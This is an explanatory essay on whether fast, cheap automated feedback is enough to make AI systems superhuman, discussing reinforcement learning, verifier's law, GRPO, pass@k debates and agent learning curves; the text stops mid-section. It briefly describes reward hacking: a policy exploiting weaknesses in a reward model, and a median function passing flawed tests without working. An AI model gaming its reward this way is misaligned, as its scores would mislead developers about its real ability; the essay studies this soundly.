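# Whether fast, cheap feedback is enough to make AI superhuman

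## The claim and the argument behind it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, its attempt receives a score, and training makes the choices that led to a high score more likely. The method has produced its most striking results where a score arrives within seconds and costs almost nothing. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero became stronger still by playing millions of games against itself. Mathematics is a more recent example. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) recalls that language models, the systems behind chatbots, had trouble with basic arithmetic four years ago. This year they solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, and he gives much of the credit to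 Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof automatically.

Robots have not kept pace. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, found robots that pick warehouse goods with over 99% reliability and others that deliver food in several cities. Robots are less capable of handling objects in homes, where laundry folding and tidying come closest to real use and assembling IKEA furniture is still at what they call an early research stage. The company Physical Intelligence has shown a robot turning a key in a lock, about five times slower than a person, but reliability averaged around 52% across the set of challenge tasks that includes this one. Few demonstrations of any kind show a robot coping with objects or rooms that were not in its training.

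One figure that the press has repeated for this gap needs care. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts robots' success at 12% on "real household tasks", against 89.4% on RLBench, a set of object-handling tasks in simulation. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* links the low figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* gives the top team 12.4% on its held-out test, meaning cases that neither the learner nor its developer has seen. But BEHAVIOR's *Call for participation* makes clear that the household activities also run in a simulator, so the two figures compare controlled tasks with long, house-scale ones, both in simulation. Robot policies evidently can fail at housework even where trials are cheap. This is weak evidence against trial and error, though, because BEHAVIOR supplied 1,950 hours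 of human demonstrations for its 2026 round, which suggests that entrants rely heavily on imitation. That round's winners were due to be named in November 2026, so 12.4% may already be out of date.

A common explanation for the contrast is that attempts can be scored quickly and cheaply in Go, programming and formal mathematics, but not in housework. This explanation leads easily to the claim that fast, cheap feedback is *enough* to make an AI system superhuman. Lee comes close to that claim when he writes that developers know how to reach superhuman performance on any task they can replicate in a training environment. But his condition is about how faithfully the environment replicates the task, and an environment can give fast, cheap feedback without being a faithful copy.

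### A program scored by its tests

Suppose a language model has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the learned rule it uses to choose each token is its *policy*. A chess program has a policy for choosing moves, and a robot has one for choosing motor commands. Writing one complete function and having it scored is an *attempt*, also called a rollout or an episode. A suite of ten tests runs the function on ten lists and checks the answers. This suite is the *verifier*, which turns each attempt into a number called the *reward*, say 1 if all ten tests pass and 0 otherwise.

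Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two of them pass. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that the token choices in the two passing functions become more probable, and the model tries again. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the methods that developers use on language models, write the aim as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)$$

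Here $x$ is a prompt drawn from a collection $\rho$, $y$ is the response that the policy $\pi$ produces, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The goal is to find the policy whose responses earn the most reward on average. In the example, the average starts at about 2/8, or 0.25, and training is meant to raise it towards 1.

That formula does not measure ability. If all ten lists have an odd number of entries, a function that sorts the list and returns the middle entry earns full reward. It fails on lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle numbers. Better tests would fix this case, but many tasks have no test suite, and the verifier is a person, a simulator, or a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit the weaknesses of such a reward model instead of improving.

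### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) named the link between checking and training "verifier's law". He starts from the fact that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether the diet does people any good. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases lets people check code without reading it.

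Verifier's law holds that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how verifiable the task is, and that tasks "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". Wei offers no unit of verifiability, so the proportion is a manner of speaking. He does list five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
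- Scalable: the verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

He cares about these because a neural network learns most when it can take many small update steps with a lot of information in each. He thinks progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there.

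Speed and cost cover only two items on the list, fast and scalable. "Fast and cheap suffices" is therefore a stronger claim than Wei's, since it predicts success on tasks that his law leaves out. For example, a news site that scores headlines by clicks can score thousands in a minute for almost nothing, but clicks track the quality of the journalism loosely at best, and readers disagree about what quality is. The stronger claim implies that a system trained on those clicks should become a superhuman editor, which Wei's law does not imply. The claim is also stronger because it predicts superhuman performance, and a system can solve every problem in a benchmark without outdoing the best people at the task.

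Wei cites the history of benchmarks as evidence. He writes that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks of the past ten years, and that virtually all of them had the first four properties. He adds that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens his case somewhat, because it means the record contains few of the hard-to-check tasks needed as a comparison to test the law.

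Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the good ones. It has worked on puzzles such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. He acknowledges that, because the goal is a single solution to one open problem, such a system is not expected to do well on problems it has not seen, as a household robot would be.

### From reward to experience

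*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) had earlier proposed a broader and more philosophical hypothesis, that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve to earn an agent as much reward as possible from its environment. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything else, including the agent's own body. The paper gives the example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To earn that reward, the robot needs perception to tell dirty plates from clean ones, motor control to handle them, memory to know where they go, and perhaps social skill to persuade young children to make less mess.

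"Reward is Enough" acknowledges that a trivial version of this claim is true, since a designer can always reward exactly the behaviour wanted. It makes the stronger claim that a *simple* reward in a *rich* environment will do, and that the choice of reward hardly matters. Even a reward for collecting round pebbles might lead an agent to use tools and vehicles and to build a pebble-collecting corporation. The paper's main example is AlphaZero, whose reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems and struggled to combine.

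The "reward is enough" hypothesis doesn't include speed or cost. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets out of each attempt, and they grant that one can construct environments in which learning fails. If feedback is cheap, the learner can make many more attempts, so it matters much less that it wastes most of them. One could read the claim that fast, cheap feedback is enough as "reward is enough" plus a bet that a large number of attempts will make up for inefficient learning.

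In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, restated the position for the age of language models. They argue that imitating human data is unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence across many important topics, and that rewards from human judges limit an agent because it cannot discover a strategy that its judges underrate. They want agents to learn from their own experience, with "grounded" rewards that come from the consequences of their actions. Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable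 Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience, with NVIDIA as a partner on the computing infrastructure.

Grounded rewards can be slow. The essay's examples include resting heart rate, exam results and the level of carbon dioxide in the air, and some of those take months or years to respond. Silver and Sutton, perhaps the two researchers most invested in learning from reward, acknowledge that quick feedback isn't available everywhere, because physical experience can come no faster than actions play out in the world. A new drug still needs trials, for example, and they suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's efforts to improve itself.

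The most directly relevant published objection concerns the reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out that reward in this theory is a single number, a scalar, while most decisions outside games involve trade-offs between several aims. Silver and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that one number can represent a weighted combination of aims, and that a solution to the general problem will cover the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues respond that weighted sums miss some good compromises.

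In a hypothetical example, a kitchen robot can work in three styles, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and care. If speed has weight $w$ and care has weight $1-w$, the styles' total scores are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. For any $w$, one of the two extreme styles scores at least 5, so the balanced style never wins, although it is the only one most people would accept in their kitchen.

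A defender can pick a different single number. The lower of the two marks, for instance, gives 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced style wins. But Vamplew and colleagues note that no scalar can represent some strict priorities, such as refusing to give up any safety for any amount of speed. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, for some tasks, no reward that depends only on the present situation can express what the designer wants. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) takes up Sutton's older idea that all goals amount to maximising a sum of rewards, and gives the conditions goals must meet for the idea to hold. The 2025 essay by Silver and Sutton does not mention the objection, but partly answers it by suggesting that a neural network could combine many signals into one reward according to what the user asks for, and that the user's complaints could correct it over time.

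The objection is weak for Go, which has one clear aim, but strong for housework. Someone must first decide how to score a kitchen that is spotless but has two broken glasses, and a faster verifier doesn't help with that decision.

### Kind and wicked environments

Psychologists studying human experts faced a similar question. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate, from wicked ones, where it is missing, late or misleading. He gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician with a reputation for recognising typhoid before symptoms appeared. The physician felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients he predicted would fall ill. His feedback was clear and nearly always confirmed his predictions, but he learned something false from it.

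Daniel Kahneman was a critic of expert judgement and Gary Klein admired the intuitions of firefighters and nurses, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when practice produces sound intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and people need prolonged practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but stock picking is too irregular for any amount of practice to produce sound intuition.

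This research is about people reaching expert level, so it applies to superhuman machines only by analogy. Machines have the advantage of more trials. A person gets thousands in a career, while a program may get a hundred million, which is enough to average out a lot of bad luck. If each score carries a random error of typical size $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent scores has an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many scores cut the error to a tenth. But averaging doesn't remove an error that has the same direction every time. That was the physician's problem, and more patients would only have made him more certain.

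### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the case for the claim runs as follows:

1. Cheap scoring allows very many attempts.
2. Enough attempts raise the score.
3. A higher score is a greater ability.
4. The score can rise past the human level.

Therefore cheap scoring is enough for superhuman ability.

The argument has a gap even if every premise is true. With more attempts, the score might rise for a while and then stall below the human level, even though a higher score is possible in principle. To close the gap, the premise linking attempts to score must be that attempts raise the score past the human level, which is a much stronger claim than that practice helps.

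Fast, cheap feedback directly supports only the part of the argument about the number of attempts, where its advantage is large. A single robot running one-minute trials nonstop would need about 190 years to match AlphaProof's hundred million proofs. A thousand robots would need about ten weeks, assuming no breakdowns and no time spent resetting objects between trials.

The other lines depend on conditions that speed and price do not settle. Attempts raise the score only if the current policy has *reach*, meaning that it already succeeds now and then, often enough to learn from its successes. A model that has never produced a working function gets a reward of 0 every time, however fast the feedback is. A higher score means greater ability only to the extent that the score has *fidelity*, which is how well it tracks the ability wanted, including after training has pushed the score up. Fidelity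 failed slightly with the odd-length lists and badly in the physician's ward. The score can pass the human level only where there is *headroom*, a gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance the verifier can recognise. Noughts and crosses has no headroom because people can already play it perfectly.

People conflate three claims about feedback. One is that feedback *suffices*, meaning that a system given the feedback will develop the ability. Go is the clearest example. AlphaZero had the rules, the result of each game and a great deal of computing power, and it learned to play at a superhuman level.

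If feedback were *necessary*, the ability would never appear without it, but language is a counterexample. In pre-training, a model learns only to predict the next token of existing text, and Liu and colleagues say that it learns general linguistic patterns, factual knowledge and reasoning abilities at this stage. The prediction error is itself a fast, cheap score, but it measures agreement with what a person wrote, and no verifier scored the model's attempts to explain a poem or translate a letter. Silver and colleagues accept that language modelling has had significant success, and argue only that it may fall short when language is used for a purpose, as when a salesperson learns which words lead to a sale.

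The most modest claim is that feedback speeds things up, and walking robots illustrate it. Decades ago, engineers built robots that walked under hand-designed control. In 2025 the company Figure instead trained a walking policy in simulation, gathering what it described as years of simulated experience in a few hours. According to Lee, Figure then moved the policy to a real robot without changes.

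Verifier's law contains two of these claims. The first, about speed, is that training gets easier as tasks get easier to check. The contrast between software and robots supports it fairly well. The second, about sufficiency, is that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. It could be false even if the first were exactly right.

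## How scored attempts become skill, and when they teach nothing

The premise that cheap scoring allows very many attempts comes down to simple arithmetic:

$$\text{attempts per day}=\frac{\text{parallel copies}\times 86{,}400}{\text{seconds per attempt}}$$

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a theorem-proving model, and each copy takes 10 seconds to write a proof and have a program check it (hard proofs would take much longer). Together, the copies would make 8.64 million scored attempts a day. The section on measuring robots describes six real robots that together completed about 107 trials a day, so the model would make roughly 80,000 times as many attempts.

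Faster robots would close only part of this gap. Even at one trial a minute without a break, the six robots would complete 8,640 trials a day, a thousandth of the proof checker's total. The rest comes from the number of copies. Running another thousand copies of a program takes some computing time, but someone has to buy, house and repair another thousand robots.

Whether so many attempts raise the score depends on what training can extract from them.

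### From a group of scores to an update

Many developers turn scores into training with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, treat as representative of current practice. GRPO compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another:

1. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem.
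2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward $\bar r$ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. The result is the attempt's *advantage*, $A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/(\sigma+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage, and lowers it for every token in attempts with a negative one.
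5. Two brakes keep the change small. One limits how far a single round of training can usefully move any token's probability, and the other penalises drift away from the original model.

In the previous section, a model wrote eight versions of a median function, and two passed. The average reward across all eight is 0.25, and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing function gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so successes get more weight when they are rarer.

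Every token in a function gets the same advantage, including comments and blank lines that had nothing to do with the result. GRPO can still separate useful choices from incidental ones, because it compares successes with failures. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive the rule, leaving out the two brakes. If $n$ of the $G$ attempts succeed, and some feature appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures, training pushes the feature up or down in proportion to

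$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

Suppose both passing functions and one of the six failures sort the list first. The bracket is then 1 − 1/6, or about +0.83, so sorting becomes more likely. Suppose also that one passing function and five failures needlessly round the numbers. For rounding, the bracket is 1/2 − 5/6, or about −0.33, so rounding becomes less likely even though it appeared in a success.

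A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate its successes. A model trained this way would copy the rounding along with everything else in that function. When Abdulsalam and colleagues ran the two methods on the same problems, rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. Both methods led the model to try shortcuts, but many more of them were invalid under rejection fine-tuning.

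Many attempts help separate useful habits from useless ones. A useless habit can appear by luck in both successes of a single group, but that luck averages out over many attempts.

### When every attempt fails

If every attempt fails, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when every attempt passes, because no attempt is better than the average. The factor $\sqrt{n(G-n)}$ in the rule above is zero in both cases and largest when half the attempts succeed. Cai and colleagues point out that the hardest problems, which a model most needs to learn from, are also the most likely to produce a group in which every attempt fails.

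If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that a group of $G$ contains at least one success is $1-(1-p)^G$. The table below shows this chance for groups of 16, along with how many successes there would be with the proof checker and with the six robots.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Proof checker, 8.64 million attempts a day | Six robots, 107 attempts a day |
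|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 864,000 successes a day | about 11 a day |
| 0.01 | 15% | 86,400 a day | about 1 a day |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 864 a day | one every 3 months |
| 0.000000001 | practically nil | one every 4 months | one every 26,000 years |

Speed clearly helps here. At a success rate of 0.0001, almost every group is wasted, but the proof checker still confirms hundreds of successes a day, while the robots succeed about four times a year. If difficulty increased gradually, a fast enough verifier might make up for any weakness in the starting policy.

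But each extra step in a problem often multiplies its difficulty. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps, where the model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.0024. With twenty such steps, the probability is about 0.000000000035, and one success would take nine years on average at the proof checker's speed. A thousand times as much hardware would let the model solve problems with fewer than six extra steps in the same time. Speed alone is therefore not enough, and something has to raise the model's success rate.

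The most important remedy is pretraining. A system choosing at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a given 50-token program with probability $10^{-250}$, which is too low for even the fastest verifier to help. A model already trained on a great deal of code starts with a workable chance. Self-play has a similar effect in Go. A beginner who plays another beginner wins about half the time, so AlphaZero had wins to learn from at the start.

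Easier practice tasks help too, because improvements in single steps also multiply. In the five-step example, raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 70% raises the success rate on the whole problem from 0.24% to about 17%. Those numbers are illustrative. Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training models only on single operations in four unfamiliar systems of algebra, then giving them problems of two to five operations. The product of a model's success rates on the single operations predicted its success on the longer problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

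Cai and colleagues combined practice at the right level with help from a teacher. They let a model try each problem up to 256 times to find which ones it could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. They then chose 20 problems from around that boundary, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, the share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 tries had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. Ordinary training with the same kind of reward lowered that share by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that a model can learn from problems it always failed before, but part of the help came from the teacher and not from the reward. That matters for superhuman ability because at some point no teacher will be able to write the solutions.

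A third remedy is partial credit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes outcome-level rewards, which stay at zero until the last token, from step-level rewards, which score each stage of the reasoning. Even without looking at the steps, a developer could reward the median function for the share of its ten tests that it passes. The model could then learn from a group of attempts that pass 0, 3 and 6 tests, even though none of the functions works. But someone has to design a score for unfinished work, and such a score can reward the wrong thing.

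### When success points to the wrong steps

A model learns little from frequent success if wrong steps lead to the correct answer about as often as right ones. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) worked out mathematically when rewarding only the final answer leads a model to the right intermediate steps. In their simplified setup, a model answers a question in $S$ steps, picking one of a fixed set of skills at each step. Training changes how likely the model is to pick each skill, but not the skills themselves.

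The outcome turns on what they call the *task-advantage ratio*. For skill $j$ at step $s$, it is

$$\rho_{s,j}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model picks skill } j \text{ at step } s)}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model picks another skill at step } s)}$$

On average, training makes the skill more likely at that step if the ratio $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. The size of the change is proportional to $1-1/\rho$, among other factors, so a ratio of 2 has a strong effect and a ratio of 1.01 has a very weak one.

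Suppose that at every step the right skill has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$, for some fixed margin $\alpha$ above zero, that every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, and that this remains true as the policy improves. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training then reaches any success rate short of 100%, with high probability. The number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, rather than exponentially, so a task twice as long takes about four times as many updates. Training is slower when the margin is small or the starting policy rarely picks the right skills.

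That theorem counts updates rather than attempts. It assumes the model keeps trying each question until it succeeds, so every update has successes to learn from. On a long task, each early success could take thousands or millions of attempts, and a fast verifier is one way to make that many attempts practical.

Successes can also be plentiful and still carry almost no information. Barzilai and colleagues use a puzzle called parity. The input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden selection of them. The model goes down the list and decides whether to include each number. Any wrong selection gives the right answer half the time, so nearly every group of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures. But a right choice about one number raises the chance of a right answer only if all the other choices are right too. When the model starts by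 choosing at random, the margin $\alpha$ is $1/2^{d-1}$, or about one in a million for 21 numbers. Barzilai and colleagues think ordinary reasoning problems are rarely like this, because a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a right answer. For example, if a model recovers from a wrong step half the time, the margin is at least 1 however long the task is.

Their other negative example is more worrying for the claim that feedback is enough, because training settles on the wrong steps. The prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal chance, and the model has to write two more digits, each 1 or 2. The verifier always accepts two 1s but accepts two 2s only if the prompt was 1, so a model that always writes two 1s gets a perfect score.

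Let $p$ be the model's initial chance of writing 1 at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds when it writes 1 again, which has probability $p$. If it writes 2 first, it succeeds when it writes 2 again *and* the prompt was 1, which has probability $(1-p)/2$. Writing 1 first is therefore more likely to succeed only when $p$ is above 1/3. A model that starts at 0.4 succeeds 40% of the time after a 1 and 30% after a 2, so training leads it to the perfect policy. A model that starts at 0.2 succeeds 20% of the time after a 1 and 40% after a 2, so training makes it write more and more 2s, and it ends up right exactly half the time. It is then hard for further training to improve the model, because the verifier rejects every mixed pair, so changing only one digit makes the results worse.

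The verifier in this example makes no errors, and we can suppose it is instant and free. Faster feedback would only bring the weaker model to 50% sooner. The example is tiny, and a method that deliberately explored unlikely answers might get past 50%. But it shows the gap in the four-step argument, which is that a model's score can stall below a level the model is able to reach.

### New ability or better aim

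If the result depends this much on the starting model, training may only make the model produce its best existing answers more often. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula that gives the chance of a useful group in GRPO. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large $k$ is a rough guide to which problems the model can solve at all.

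*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that training with automatically checked answers raised the share of problems a model solved in one attempt (pass@1), but that the base model often matched or overtook the trained one when both had many attempts. The paper concluded that current training mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already produce.

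Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Wang and colleagues treat pass@k as an average over problems with different success rates, and a small calculation in that spirit shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to 0.1%, pass@1 rises to about 45% and pass@256 falls to about 61%. The trained model is much more useful for someone who wants one answer, but it will probably fail the second problem even with 256 attempts.

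In *ProRL* (2025), by contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that longer training let a model solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve even when sampled many times.

Pass@k cannot settle the question by itself. A model that fails 1,024 times might succeed on the next attempt, so failure at any finite $k$ doesn't prove that an ability is absent. The measure can also exaggerate what a base model can do, because it usually checks only the final answer. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that these studies often use, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would get about 23% of the problems right with 256 tries at each. Outsiders also don't know what was in most language models' pretraining data, so a strategy that looks new after further training may already have been in that data.

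Abdulsalam and colleagues designed their experiment to remove the last two difficulties. They built an artificial language of 20 letters in which certain strings can contract to a single letter. For example, if *nd* contracts to *q*, *iq* to *s* and *qs* to *a*, then *ndiq* becomes *qiq*, then *qs*, then *a*. They pretrained a small model from scratch on chains of such single steps, some expanding a string and some contracting it. They then trained it with GRPO to contract a whole string to a target letter. The reward depended only on whether the output had the right form and ended on the right letter. The researchers separately checked whether each step was valid.

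The problems came in five levels of difficulty. The ordinary step-by-step solution fit within the model's 256-token output limit only on the first level, so the harder levels required a shortcut. The base model solved none of the 32 test problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries each. After training on only the three easier levels, the model solved problems on the two hardest within 16 tries. It did so by merging several steps into one valid step, which had never appeared in its pretraining. Merged steps began to spread about 5,000 rounds into training and became more common than single steps after about 12,500.

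Zero successes in 1,024 tries is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3% on any one problem. Even at that rate, 16 tries would produce a success less than 5% of the time, so the change is large either way, and the audit shows that the new solutions were not lucky guesses. The bigger limitation is that the hard levels are hard only because of the word limit. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved them by the long route. The model learned to compress a procedure it already had the parts for, which is a real gain but different from finding an idea it had no parts for.

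When pretraining contained few long runs of consecutive contractions, the model later developed hardly any merged steps. Adding more contractions to pretraining didn't help if they were scattered.

Because the artificial language used fixed strings, the model might have merely memorised shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, this time asking it to simplify logic circuits. On the four levels that needed shortcuts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 tries, whereas its starting version rarely solved any within 1,024. In 7 of 9 cases, the trained model also correctly applied a simplification that training had never required but that was closely related to what it had learned. It failed in all 11 cases that called for a simplification with a different structure.

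Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which of a model's decisions training changes. They gave 120 AIME problems to the base version of Qwen3-4B and to a copy they had trained with GRPO. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of token positions. This hybrid reached 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the gain from training.

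Some of the changes were superficial. The trained model always began its solutions in much the same way, and forcing the base model to start with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned when to do such things.

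This result is weaker evidence for sharpening than it may seem. Four per cent of a solution that averages 6,200 tokens is about 250 decisions, and each one alters everything the base model writes afterwards. The experiment shows where the gain arises, but not whether the base model would ever have made those 250 choices by itself. The pass@k evidence from the same models is also mixed. At 256 attempts, the base and trained models were level at 61.6% and 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The decisions that training added may therefore help more than the trained model's own pass@k suggests, because training also made its answers less varied.

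Wang and colleagues suggest how both camps could be right. Training may only make a model more reliable at single steps, but because the chances of success at each step multiply, that can turn a problem the model almost never solved into one it solves regularly. On this view, the dispute is partly about whether to call that a new ability.

If training only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, then at best it will solve on the first try what the base model solves in a great many tries. That could still be superhuman, but only where the base model occasionally produces superhuman answers. If training can also combine old procedures into new ones, each round brings harder problems within reach, and the model can then learn from its scored attempts at them. The controlled experiments show fairly convincingly that this can happen, but they use small models and short,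 tidy tasks, so they don't show how long the process continues before the model runs out of useful procedures to combine.

### A learning curve with a ceiling

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a project of ByteDance's research group Seed, offers some evidence on how long improvement from feedback lasts, although in a different setting. It tested AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and edit files, on 134 long tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts needed about 57 hours per task on average, and the agents had at least 12. The whole study covers about 38,000 hours of work.

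The agents got two kinds of feedback. They could run their own fast, local tests and simulations as often as they liked. They could also submit their work to a separate judge, which took longer and scored it against hidden cases. Much professional work has this structure. A programmer runs quick tests all day, but waits longer to find out whether the program works in real use.

Unlike in GRPO, the feedback did not change the models' parameters, so an agent could keep what it learned only in its files, its notes and the text in its context window. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 out of 100 when it worked for 12 hours without a break, and 36.1 when it made six fresh two-hour attempts and kept the best. The fresh attempts are equivalent to pass@6, so the 6.9-point difference is what experience added beyond repetition. More feedback from the judge did not always mean a better result.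 Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 across the full benchmark while submitting its work less often.

Progress on single tasks was jagged, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed a smooth curve:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent on the task, $S_{\max}$ is the level the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises. If $\beta$ were 1, an agent would reach 90% of $S_{\max}$ after nine times $t_{\text{mid}}$, and 99% after 99 times $t_{\text{mid}}$. The raw scores also rose more slowly over time. Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 50.9 after ten and 51.3 after twelve.

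Taken literally, a finite $S_{\max}$ means that an agent's skill has a limit that more feedback of the same kind can't raise. If that limit is below the level of the best people, more feedback won't be enough for the agent to match them. If it is above that level, the curve doesn't rule out superhuman skill, although the last part of the improvement could take a very long time.

The data don't support such a literal reading. The scores run from 0 to 100, so any curve that fits them has to flatten eventually. The formula has a ceiling built in, so the fit can estimate the ceiling's height but cannot test whether it exists. *EdgeBench* compares the formula with three other S-shaped curves that also have ceilings, and their typical errors are almost the same, between 0.39 and 0.40 points. Curves that agree this closely over the hours measured can still level off at different heights. A straight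 line in the logarithm of time, which has no ceiling, fits worse, with an error of 0.72 points. But it has one fewer adjustable number, and it could not hold over the long run anyway because it would eventually pass 100.

The time range is short as well. The 12-hour fits cover all 134 tasks and five models, the 28-hour fits cover 80 tasks and four models, and the 72-hour fits cover only 18 tasks and two models. Zhu and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of the 12-hour run to within one point. That is a good forecast, but it less than doubles the time. A claim about unlimited feedback has to extend a three-day curve indefinitely, and a late breakthrough on a few hard tasks would not show up in that curve beforehand. Their theory of the curve assumes that each partial success helps unlock others, and they warn that it can fail where a task has a strong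 bottleneck. They describe $S_{\max}$ as what is attainable over the period they fitted, "not necessarily as an absolute upper bound on performance".

Each ceiling also applies to only one fixed model. On 18 of the tasks, where models of different ages made similarly poor first attempts, the amount the best models gained in two hours doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. A plateau for one model is therefore weak evidence about how the next model will do. It is better evidence about the same model's next few days of work, when extra hours of feedback bring smaller and smaller gains on these curves.

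## Whether a higher score means greater ability

A rising learning curve shows that a system is getting better at its task only if the score has fidelity. The median function's test suite lacked fidelity because it left out even-length lists.

Programming and mathematics are good places to test whether a higher score means greater ability, because computers already score attempts at them quickly and cheaply. If scores stop reflecting ability even there, fast scoring isn't enough to make them a reliable measure of it.

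### Noise, blind spots and exploitable errors

A verifier can go wrong in at least three ways, and extra attempts affect each of them differently.

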